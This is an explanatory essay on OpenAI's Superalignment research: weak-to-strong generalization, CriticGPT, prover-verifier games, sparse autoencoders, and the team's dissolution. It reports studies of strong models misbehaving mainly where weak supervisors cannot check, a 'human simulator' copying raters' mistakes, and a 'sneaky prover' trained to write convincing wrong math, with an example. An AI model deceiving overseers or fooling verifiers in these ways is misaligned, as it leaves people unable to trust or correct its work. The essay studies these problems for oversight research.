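This result is mixed for the team's plan. Passing supervision up through a chain of models can work better than going straight from the weakest to the strongest, at least in chess. But it did not help with reward modeling, the task most like the one the plan would need it for. The experiment also used only three steps between existing models, a much easier test than a long series of handovers to models that nobody has built yet.

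### Generative finetuning for reward models

The researchers had some success with a different approach to reward modeling. They suspected that base models might not clearly represent which replies people prefer. Earlier research had found that a language model trained only to predict the text of online reviews learns to represent whether a review is positive, without seeing any ratings. The researchers therefore tried training models to predict the text of the ChatGPT data in the same way.

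Before training on the weak labels, the student learned to predict the text of the conversations and replies, an extra step called generative finetuning. This step used every reply, including those that raters had ranked worst, and ignored the rankings, so it should not have revealed which replies people preferred. Some information may still have leaked, because people or stronger models had written some of the replies.

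Generative finetuning raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. Because it also improved reward models trained on correct labels, comparing the finetuned students with the original ceiling model would have overstated their PGR. The researchers therefore gave the ceiling model the same finetuning, and the gain remained.

When the researchers also used the correct labels to choose the best point to stop training, PGR on reward modeling reached about 30 to 40 percent, similar to some results on the other tasks. But that figure includes the gain from using those labels, which a legitimate method could not do. With a legitimate method, most of the gap on reward modeling remained open.

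A related test suggests that students learn more from weak labels than their answers show. The researchers used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal values without changing the model. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained on correct labels averaged 72 percent accuracy on the base model, compared with 82 percent for full finetuning on correct labels. The same kind of probe reached 78 percent after the researchers finetuned the model on weak labels, so the flawed labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the model. The probe also needs correct labels, so it can't be used as it stands, but one that works with weak labels might benefit from the effect.

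### What didn't help

Burns and colleagues tried many other methods and reported the failures in an appendix. One kept only the 5 to 20 percent of weak labels that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were very poor, around 60 percent correct, but not when they were 70 to 80 percent correct. The researchers found no significant improvement from several standard ways of limiting how much a model changes during finetuning, from losses designed for mislabeled data, or from asking the student to give the same answer when a question was rephrased. They had not tuned these methods carefully, so some may work better than the early tests suggest.

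The researchers also tested a different kind of imperfect supervision, in which the labels are all correct but cover only easy problems. People might well be able to judge a superhuman model's simpler work but not its hardest. In chess, models finetuned on easy puzzles did well on average across all puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Preliminary results on language tasks were more promising, but the researchers used GPT-4 to estimate which questions were easy, and they warned that errors in those estimates could have made the results look better.

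### What Burns and colleagues concluded

Burns and colleagues' main warning was about RLHF. In their December 2023 paper, they wrote that their results are evidence that "naive RLHF will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work". The wording was weaker in the abstract ("may scale poorly") and in OpenAI's announcement ("could"). In the peer-reviewed version for ICML 2024, a machine learning conference, they also changed "will likely" to "may" in the list of findings.

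The softer wording fits the evidence better. If people's judgments of superhuman work bring out as little of a model's ability as the weak labels did on the ChatGPT data, the resulting reward model would be only a little better than the people who trained it. That is a good reason for concern, but the researchers measured only the reward models' accuracy and never used one to train an assistant, so they had no direct evidence of how RLHF as a whole would turn out. The full process could also do worse than the accuracy figures suggest, because reinforcement learning pushes a model toward any answer the reward model scores too highly. They left it to future research to test whether reward models trained with weak supervision can withstand that pressure.

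The researchers still called their results "highly encouraging". Simple methods had produced large improvements within a few months of the team's founding. But no method worked consistently on all three tasks, and the researchers described their methods as proofs of concept that they wouldn't recommend using.

The team's plan might not require a jump as large as the widest in the experiment. Burns and colleagues suggested, as an example, that people might only have to supervise models about four orders of magnitude of effective compute beyond their own level. It is hard to place a person on that scale, and it is also unclear whether a small model is a fair stand-in for a human supervisor.

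OpenAI's researchers argued that even excellent scores would not be enough to trust a weak-to-strong method with a superhuman model. People would also need to understand when and why it works. A more immediate goal was to train GPT-4 to follow instructions using only GPT-3-level supervision, which would make alignment cheaper right away. OpenAI released code with the paper so that others could run their own weak-to-strong experiments. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents.

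## Can a weak model stand in for a human supervising a superhuman one?

The weak-to-strong experiment is useful for alignment only if a small model supervising GPT-4 is enough like a person supervising a superhuman model. That depends on at least three things. Human mistakes would have to be about as hard for a superhuman model to copy as a small model's mistakes are for GPT-4. The superhuman model's knowledge would have to be about as easy to bring out as GPT-4's is. And a strong model that scores well would have to behave well on the questions its supervisor can't judge, since people will most need a superhuman model for those.

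Burns and colleagues doubted that a weak model's mistakes were comparable to a human's, or a strong model's knowledge to a superhuman model's, and they ran small experiments on both questions. Other researchers later worked out when a strong model can outperform the weak one that supervises it, and tested how strong models behave in cases the weak one can't judge.

### Copying human mistakes

GPT-4's pretraining on human-written text gave it a lot of practice predicting how people answer questions and very little predicting how a small language model does. A superhuman model trained in a similar way would probably be very good at predicting what a human rater will say, including when the rater is wrong. Training on human labels could then teach it to give the rater's answer instead of its own best one. Alignment researchers call a model that does this a human simulator. Burns and colleagues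 thought this might be less of a problem in their experiment than it will be for superhuman models, so their results may be too optimistic.

To see how much this could matter, the researchers made the weak supervisor's labels as easy as possible to copy. They added "I think this is correct. What do you think?" to every question, or the same line with "incorrect", depending on the supervisor's label. The student could then match the label by repeating a word from the question. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with naive finetuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 (±0.108) with the confidence loss. Given that margin of error, the average gain with the confidence loss may have been zero, although it still helped on several tasks.

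This is a harsher test than a superhuman model would face, because a real question won't contain the rater's answer and the model would have to predict it. But a model that has learned a lot about people might do this quite accurately. Almost all of the improvement on the language tasks disappeared once copying was easy, which gives an idea of how bad the result could be.

The pattern of a supervisor's mistakes matters as well as their number. Suppose a supervisor mislabels three questions in ten. If the mistakes are random, most labels in any large group of similar questions are right, and a student that answers similar questions alike will be more accurate than its labels. If the supervisor instead mislabels all the long questions, the student can learn a simple rule that reproduces every mistake.

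Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers that read a language model's internal values for a set of science questions. The supervisor used only some of the values and the student used all of them, so the student could copy the supervisor exactly. The student did little better than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random mistakes to one supervisor's labels, the student recovered about that supervisor's original accuracy, which suggests that it filtered out the random mistakes and kept the supervisor's own.

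They found the same sensitivity when they finetuned whole models. For each dataset, they made several sets of labels with the same error rate as the weak supervisor. They put the wrong labels on random questions in one set, and on the longest or shortest questions in others. In two more sets, they mislabeled the questions that the ceiling model was least sure of, or those it got right with the most confidence. The students' results varied widely across these sets. Students often kept improving throughout training when the mistakes were random, but they learned to copy mistakes on the longest questions much faster than a small model's mistakes.

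Two supervisors with the same accuracy can produce very different students. The performance gap recovered (PGR) with a small model as supervisor is therefore weak evidence about human supervisors, unless their mistakes follow a similar pattern to the model's. Human mistakes are unlikely to be random. For example, raters who favor long or confident answers make mistakes that a model could easily learn to predict.

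### Knowledge that people never wrote down

The other problem Burns and colleagues raised was what the large model already knew. GPT-4's pretraining data almost certainly contained simple science questions like those in the experiment, along with people's answers, so the weak labels only had to point GPT-4 toward something it had seen people do. A superhuman model's most important abilities may never appear in human text, because the model may develop them through reinforcement learning or by working out patterns for itself. Such abilities could be harder to bring out.

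The team's image experiment avoids part of this problem. Its strong models were pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. After training on labels from AlexNet, the weak supervisor, they still classified images more accurately than AlexNet did. This is good evidence that weak labels can bring out knowledge that people never demonstrated in a model's pretraining data. But people recognize objects easily, so the experiment doesn't show whether weak labels could also bring out an ability that people lack.

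Both problems probably make the results better than they would be with a superhuman model, so I would trust the experiment's failures more than its successes.

Students did poorly on reward modeling even though the mistakes were hard to copy and the pretraining data was full of human examples. Plain training on human ratings is unlikely to do better when the mistakes are easier to copy and the pretraining data has fewer human examples. The good results on the language tasks may not carry over at all.

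Burns and colleagues answer such objections with a modest claim. In earlier experiments, people had supervised models weaker than themselves. The team described their work only as removing that difference, "not as providing a final, perfectly analogous setup", and wanted later researchers to find and fix the remaining differences. This is a fair defense of running the experiment, but it gives no reason to expect similar scores with superhuman models.

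### When a student can beat its teacher

A mathematical account of the effect might help by showing which features of the experiment matter. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) distinguished two ways a student can outperform its teacher. It can correct labels the teacher got wrong, and it can answer questions the teacher left unlabeled.

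Their example is a crude teacher that labels film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. Suppose a negative review complains of "incredible boredom". The teacher labels it positive, but correctly labels a paraphrase with "horrible boredom" negative. A student that treats paraphrases alike can't match both labels. If it copies the teacher's mistake, it also mislabels the paraphrase, which adds to its training error. When most wrongly labeled reviews have enough correctly labeled paraphrases, the student's training error is lower if it doesn't copy the mistakes.

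For a student that always gives neighbors the same answer, one of their theorems comes down to:

student's true error ≤ student's disagreement with the labels + α × (1 − 1.5c)

Here α is the share of labels that are wrong, and c measures how closely the correctly and wrongly labeled reviews are connected. If a large enough group makes up a share p of the correctly labeled reviews, its neighbors must make up more than c × p of the wrongly labeled ones. Suppose a fifth of the labels are wrong and the student disagrees with 15 percent of all labels. If c is 0.8, the student's true error is at most 0.15 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.11, below the teacher's 0.2. If c is zero, the limit rises to 0.35, so improvement isn't guaranteed.

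Lang and colleagues tested this on real film reviews. The student was a simple classifier on top of a pretrained language model. The table gives the student's worst error in five training runs.

| True opinion | Teacher's error | Student's error on reviews with a label | Student's error on reviews without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected many of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but none, on balance, on positive ones. The theory had suggested this difference, since c measured 0.85 for negative reviews and only 0.50 for positive ones. The student did much better than guessing on unlabeled reviews of both kinds.

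The theory also explains why it is so harmful for a student to be able to copy its teacher easily. Lang and colleagues describe a student that sees a review only as a list of words. It can match every label the teacher gives by relying only on "incredible" and "horrible", and learn nothing else. Burns and colleagues created much the same problem for GPT-4 when they wrote the teacher's label into the question.

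Another line of theory ties the student's gain to how much it disagrees with its teacher. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved that the student's error can differ from the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. A student that agrees with its teacher almost everywhere can therefore be only slightly better. Naive finetuning trains the student to agree, so the better the training works, the less the student can improve on its teacher. Disagreement doesn't guarantee improvement, because the same limit allows the student to be worse than its teacher by the same amount.

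A stronger result holds for problems where the model predicts a number instead of choosing a category. Moses Charikar and others showed in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. Yao and colleagues extended this to another measure of error, with an added assumption about the models' confidence. They also found that a student that closely imitates its teacher takes on the teacher's errors in confidence. People supervising a superhuman model would want to know when it is unsure, and a badly calibrated teacher could make the model's confidence misleading.

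Later work has tried to explain why the student can outperform its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier theory: the student has more capacity, its training restrains it more, or training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's mistakes. The paper studies whether a student with none of these advantages could still outperform its teacher, and how the number of examples the teacher labels affects the answer. According to the survey of earlier work in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), Wu and Sahai proved that even in a simple model, the student can go from generalizing well to guessing at random.

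*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) comes closest to the team's own explanation, that weak labels bring out what the student has already partly learned. In its mathematical model, pretraining has narrowed the student's search for a feature, such as whether a reply is safe, from d dimensions to a much smaller number, s, but has not identified the feature exactly. Labels from a weak teacher that specializes in this feature then let the student find it using on the order of s^1.5 examples, however large d is. If s is 100 and d is 10,000, that is on the order of 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

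In this model the student also keeps its other abilities, some of which it would lose in ordinary finetuning. But the teacher's errors limit how precisely the student can find the feature. The proof also assumes that pretraining has already taught the student much of what it needs, and nobody knows whether that will be true for abilities beyond human level. Awano and Suzuki checked their results only on synthetic data.

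One popular idea is to refine the weak labels before training on them, for instance by having the strong model improve them. Under the assumptions researchers usually make, both refinement and plain training on weak labels provably leave some error that they cannot remove. An ideal procedure would do better, but it takes too much computation to use. This result doesn't rule out other practical methods, but it suggests that refining the labels will not be enough.

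Experiments since 2023 have improved on the original methods in some cases. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student trains on its own answer when it appears to know the right one, and on the weak label otherwise. On three of OpenAI's language benchmarks, this beat methods that always use the weak labels. Like the confidence loss, it depends on the student's own answers being good.

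*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when the supervisor and the model it trains are closer in size. A model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a network) improved more under a supervisor of the same size than under one with 1.5 billion. This may be partly because a larger supervisor is a better one, but the result is still discouraging for people who will have to supervise models far more capable than they are.

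### Mistakes where the supervisor can't see

A student model that is more accurate than its supervisor on average could still misbehave mostly on the questions its supervisor can't judge. Yang, Shen and colleagues tested this in *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) and presented the results at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025.

They used freely available models, including the original GPT-2 and models from Meta and Mistral. In most cases the student models outperformed their supervisors, so the basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's private models. Yao and colleagues ran their own experiments on GPT-2 and the open Pythia models, but the two groups share several members, so their results are not fully independent.

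The students had to learn harmlessness, defined as picking the less harmful of two replies. The researchers trained each student on a weak model's labels for 4,000 pairs of replies, then trained it again from the start with a second goal that worked against the first. In one version, the training rewarded the student for favoring a harmful reply more strongly whenever it had already picked one. In a more realistic version, the student also learned from 4,000 examples of helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

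The second goal turned some right answers into wrong ones. Yang and colleagues define the deception score as the share of these new errors that fell on questions the strong model could answer confidently after training on correct labels, but the weak model could not. If the second goal makes 100 right answers wrong and 40 of them are on such questions, the score is 0.4.

In the reward modeling tests, every score was around 0.2 or higher, and some passed 0.5, especially with the smallest GPT-2 as supervisor. Scores rose as the gap between the weak and strong models grew. The pattern was the same when the researchers trained models directly on the supervisor's preferences, without the probabilities behind them.

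Yang and colleagues treat any score above zero as deception. That threshold is low, because some spoiled answers would fall on these questions by chance. More would do so as the strong model improved, since it could answer more questions that its supervisor couldn't. They checked this with the largest GPT-2 as supervisor and found that the score grew faster than the number of such questions. They concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

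A simpler explanation is that where the supervisor is unsure, its labels are often wrong or close to 50–50, so they do little to hold the student to the original goal, and the student can easily learn a competing one. A student could show the whole pattern without learning which questions its supervisor can answer. This would also explain why one of their remedies failed. They kept only the labels that were correct and confident, which left the student with no guidance on the questions where the supervisor was unsure.

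If a model's harmful behavior is concentrated where people can't see it, their checks will miss it, whether or not the model intended that. Training through a model of intermediate size lowered the scores somewhat, presumably because the intermediate model understood some questions that the weakest one didn't. Yang and colleagues considered this only a partial solution.

### Using the weak model as a critic

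The original experiment underrates human supervisors in one respect. The small model labels each question once and has no further part in the training, whereas a person can ask questions, point out problems and request another attempt. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the weak model a role closer to a person's. The strong model answers a question, the weak model criticizes the answer, and the strong model revises it. The critic doesn't need to know the solution, because it may be enough to notice that the answer ignores a condition in the question.

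They tested this on difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond), following detailed instructions (IFEval) and 60 mathematics competition problems (AIME). The weak models had roughly a quarter or a fifth as many parameters as the strong ones. The table gives the percentage of questions solved in one attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Test | One attempt, alone | One attempt, with critic | 16 attempts, alone | 16 attempts, with critic |
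|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| IFEval | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 |
| AIME | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

The results for 16 attempts are less useful for supervision, because someone still has to recognize which attempt is right. With a single attempt, the gain was large only on IFEval. On AIME it was two problems out of 60.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the critic. Jin and colleagues did not test a strong model that criticizes and revises its own work, so some of the improvement may come just from having a second try. Another of their tests suggests this. They reused critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. With these bad critiques, the strong model still solved 88.0 percent of IFEval tasks within 16 attempts, compared with 77.8 percent alone. On GPQA Diamond, though, bad critiques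 eliminated the gain, so the quality of the criticism clearly mattered there.

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as it would after a useful critique, but without the critic. Its average score on IFEval rose from 61.6 to 68.7 percent at the best point in training. On a set of 121 science questions, its score rose from 38.2 to 42.7 percent, then fell to 39.3 percent by the end of training.

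For this training, the researchers kept only the critiques that led to a correct revised answer. The method makes supervision easier for the weak model, but selecting the training data requires correct answers, which people won't have for work they can't judge.

### What would show that the analogy holds

Burns and colleagues suggested testing the analogy directly by having third-grade children supervise the strongest current models and seeing whether the results look similar. A careful version would also use a small model that is as accurate as the children on the same questions, and train one copy of a large model on each set of labels. The analogy would be much better supported if both copies recovered a similar share of the gap, repeated a similar share of their supervisors' mistakes, and improved with the same methods. If the copy trained on the children's labels repeated many more mistakes,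 human errors would be easier to copy than the small model's, and the original results would be too optimistic.

Settling the question about knowledge that no person has requires tasks where the correct answers come from something other than human judgment, so children's labels would not be enough. Chess is one candidate, because chess programs play better than any person. People could label positions as well as they can, a model could train on those labels, and a chess program could score the model's answers. Mathematics is another, since a computer can check a formal proof that few people could follow.

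Successfully predicting a student's error would be more convincing still. Burns and colleagues asked whether researchers could estimate this error without any correct labels and extrapolate it across many orders of magnitude in model size. The theory of disagreement is a start, because researchers can count how often a student and its teacher disagree without knowing which is right. So far, the theory guarantees an improvement only under assumptions that nobody has shown to hold for large language models. Researchers could test such estimates now on tasks where they can look up the answers afterward, but with a superhuman model they would have to rely on the estimates alone.

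## What other research did the team produce?

The weak-to-strong experiment came from one of several groups within the Superalignment team. Other groups worked on scalable oversight, games between AI models, and interpretability. Each completed a major paper, and all three came out in June and July 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team.

Footnotes in the papers credit these groups by name but only as a whole, so being listed as an author doesn't prove that someone belonged to the team. Some authors, including Leike, had left OpenAI before the papers appeared. The interpretability researchers thanked him and Sutskever for leading the team, and their colleague David Farhi for supporting the work after the two left.

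### A model that finds bugs

The team's plan relied on AI models to point out flaws that people would miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) built such a model for computer code. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, reads a question and an answer, quotes passages with apparent flaws and comments on each one. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function meant to open only files inside the folder "/safedir". The function checked whether a file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass.

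Training a critic is difficult because people who can't find a bug also can't tell which critique of the code is right. The researchers dealt with this by having bugs planted, much as Leike had proposed to Filan in 2023. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then described it as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs hard to find, the researchers asked the contractors to run an existing AI critic on the code three times and check that it missed the bug at least once.

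The same contractors then compared three AI critiques of the code with their own description. They knew where the bug was, so they could easily see which critiques identified it. The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF, with a reward model trained on the contractors' ratings of critiques. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests. The researchers suspected this was because contractors agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to look for.

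For comparison, other contractors reviewed the code without help. They had a median of five years' experience programming in Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. On planted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80 percent of the time. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the bugs than the contractors. McAleese and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT without the special training.

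The contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and some didn't know the software libraries involved. McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely still beat the models. But contractors like these rated ChatGPT's answers, so the result shows that the human feedback OpenAI was using missed many bugs.

It is less clear how well CriticGPT did on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. McAleese and colleagues reported that raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63 percent of these cases. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives 63 percent as the rate at which raters preferred CriticGPT to ChatGPT. Both could be true, but one is probably a mistake. These bugs were also easier for people to find, because a human rater had already caught every one.

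The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer and the critique, and in 24 percent of cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24 percent covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and the critiques may have persuaded some reviewers of problems that didn't exist.

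### More bugs found, more false alarms

The researchers found that longer critiques were more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to contain trivial complaints and describe bugs that did not exist. CriticGPT raised fewer of these false alarms than ChatGPT but many more than people did.

The researchers used a search to control the balance between catching bugs and raising false alarms. CriticGPT starts four critiques, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, continues each in four ways, and repeats this until there are 28 candidates. The search then picks the critique with the highest total of the reward model's score and a bonus for each passage the critique comments on. A larger bonus favors longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms.

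Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques deleted many of its comments and sometimes added their own. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's but contained fewer false alarms, a better balance than any setting of the search achieved. Other raters preferred these reviews to unaided human reviews a little over 60 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean that the help made no difference.

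McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best for training a model, because it was too expensive to collect a full set of ratings at each setting and train a model on each set. So they had no direct evidence that a model trained on critic-assisted ratings would write better code. It might not, since OpenAI acknowledged that raters sometimes mislabeled an answer after reading about an invented bug. If the critic keeps inventing the same kind of bug, a strong model could easily learn the resulting labeling errors.

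The test code was also short, and each bug was in one place. An automated alignment researcher would produce long projects whose mistakes might be spread over many files, and the team had not tested critics on such projects. OpenAI said in June 2024 that it was starting to use similar critics in its RLHF. Researchers including Jin and colleagues in 2026 have since used critics to improve a model's answers directly.

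### Training a model to be easy to check

Another way to help human overseers is to have the strong model write answers that need less expertise to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call this property legibility. They first showed that ordinary training can destroy it. When they rewarded a large model from the GPT-4 family only for reaching the right answer to grade-school math problems, its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem several ways and eventually became mostly unintelligible.

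According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), contractors who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions as on those from less optimized models. Most adults can solve these problems, so the difficulty came from how the solutions were written.

To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other. The prover, a large model, writes solutions. The verifier, with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover's instructions assign it one of two roles at random:

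- The helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
- The sneaky prover earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

For each problem, the researchers compared a solution's score with the average for its batch. If the average is 2, a correct solution with a score of 3 gets a reward of 1 in the helpful role, and a wrong one with the same score gets −1. These rewards are reversed in the sneaky role. Any solution that scores below average gets −1, whether it is right or wrong, so the prover has to be convincing in both roles. A version that put correctness first worked less well, apparently because the two roles developed different styles and the verifier could distinguish them without checking the math.

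After each round, the researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and started again with fresh copies of both models, so a trick that fooled one verifier stopped working on the next. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution correctly made Shawna 9, then gave 5 times 9 as 36. By the third round, the sneaky prover multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic is correct, and a hurried reader could easily miss the wrong multiplier.

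The verifiers became harder to fool over successive rounds. Kirchner and colleagues tested them by training new sneaky provers to attack them. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. Some attacks worked on a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until the fifth round. The researchers warned that they had tried only a few kinds of attack.

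### What human checkers gained and lost

Although the aim was to help people, no people took part in the training game. Kirchner and colleagues collected about 16,000 judgments from 75 contractors, who checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the model before training, and it solved many more problems. OpenAI said it improved half as much as a model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax, a form of the alignment tax Leike had discussed.

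In a pilot study of 10 contractors, people also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes as the rounds went on. This would support using a small verifier as a reasonable stand-in for a person, because the same mistakes fooled both. But the researchers call the pilot potentially flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may just have been getting tired.

The results depended heavily on the relative sizes of the two models. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because the prover could easily predict its mistakes. The researchers hadn't tuned these cases carefully. Still, if a verifier can be too weak for the game to work, a person may be too weak to act as the verifier for a superhuman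 model.

The method also needs problems with known answers, since the rewards depend on whether each solution is right. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a model trained to write clearly on these problems would do the same where answers aren't known, but they trained on a single set of easy problems and didn't test this. The sneaky prover might help train critics like CriticGPT by planting subtle errors, which contractors had done by hand.

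The legibility tax may be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way it can and training another to rewrite the solution for readers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, used this approach to train a "translator" that turns a fixed solver's solutions into a form that a weaker model can check. The solver then doesn't have to give up accuracy to be clear. But a clear translation may leave out how the solver actually reached its answer, which an overseer looking for deception would want to know.

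### Looking inside GPT-4

Besides using critics and verifiers to judge what a model writes, the team wanted to check what happens inside it. That work began before the team existed. In May 2023, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, the small units that make up much of the network. GPT-4 read text that activated a neuron and proposed what the neuron responded to, such as a topic or phrase. It then used this explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and the accuracy of the prediction became the explanation's score. OpenAI released explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2 and called the explanations imperfect.

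The scores could be too high for explanations that were too broad. Bills and colleagues had found a feature that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every use of "stop" would still score well. Other researchers later tested the explanations directly and found high error rates even among the most confident ones.

One likely reason is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them. At each step, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. The autoencoder converts this list into a much longer one, in which nearly every entry is zero, and is trained to rebuild the original list from the nonzero entries. If the training works, each entry in the longer list, called a latent, responds to one recognizable feature of the text.

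Six of the people who had worked on the neuron explanations were among the authors of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). Their version comes down to two formulas:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the list of activations, z is the list of latents and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offset b to minimize the squared difference between x and x̂. TopK keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so researchers can choose exactly how many are active. Earlier autoencoders used a penalty to keep most latents at zero, which also shrank the active ones.

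Another problem with large autoencoders is that many latents "die", meaning they stop responding to any input. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of them died in the researchers' tests. Gao and colleagues started the encoder as a mirror image of the decoder and trained dead latents to account for whatever the others had missed. With these changes, they trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens (short pieces of text), and only 7 percent of the latents died.

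### How much of GPT-4 the autoencoder missed

To measure what the autoencoder had left out, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with its reconstruction of them. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much pretraining compute.

The same autoencoder scores 98.2 percent on a more common measure, which compares the damage from using its reconstruction with the damage from setting all the activations to zero. Setting them to zero harms the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction seems excellent, so the comparison with compute is much more informative. The part the autoencoder fails to capture could matter more for alignment than its size suggests, because nobody knows what is in it and a search for signs of deception would not cover it.

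The latents were often useful. The researchers used 61 test datasets to check whether single latents from GPT-2 matched known features, such as a text's sentiment or language, and larger autoencoders generally did better. Removing one latent also had a fairly narrow effect, equivalent to changing the model's predictions for 10 to 14 percent of its vocabulary, compared with about 60 percent for removing one of the model's original activations.

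The results on GPT-4 were less clear. OpenAI acknowledged in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* that many features were hard to interpret, and that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid. Larger language models also needed larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy. That is discouraging for a team preparing for models far beyond GPT-4, although Gao and colleagues thought better techniques and more scale might solve the problem of unclear features.

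Gao and colleagues published the paper at ICLR in 2025. EleutherAI, an open research group, combined the two lines of work by having language models explain the latents of sparse autoencoders. It estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. Cheap explanations make it practical to search through millions of latents, but researchers still have to check whether the explanations are right.

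### Grants for outside researchers

The team also tried to bring more people into alignment research. In December 2023, the same month it released the weak-to-strong paper, it launched a $10 million grant program with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Weak-to-strong generalization was among the subjects the team most wanted to fund.

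OpenAI's share of the money is uncertain. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization. If so, OpenAI paid at most $5 million. The whole fund would have covered five of the largest grants or a hundred of the smallest.

Both funders have since supported similar work elsewhere. Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded in 2024, has awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects through its AI safety program. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, according to Gend's *OpenAI Funds Research*. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the project, which funds independent alignment research with grants of up to £1 million.

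## Why did the team end in May 2024?

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in the week of May 13, 2024, five months after launching the grant program. Both of its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had resigned earlier that week. Leike wrote that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety, while Sutskever wrote that he was confident in the company and had another project in mind. Most accounts of what went wrong begin in November 2023, when Sutskever helped fire Sam Altman.

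### The board crisis of November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (Fortune, 2023). The board's stated reason was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever, who was the chief scientist and a board member, voted for the firing, and the board chose him to tell Altman.

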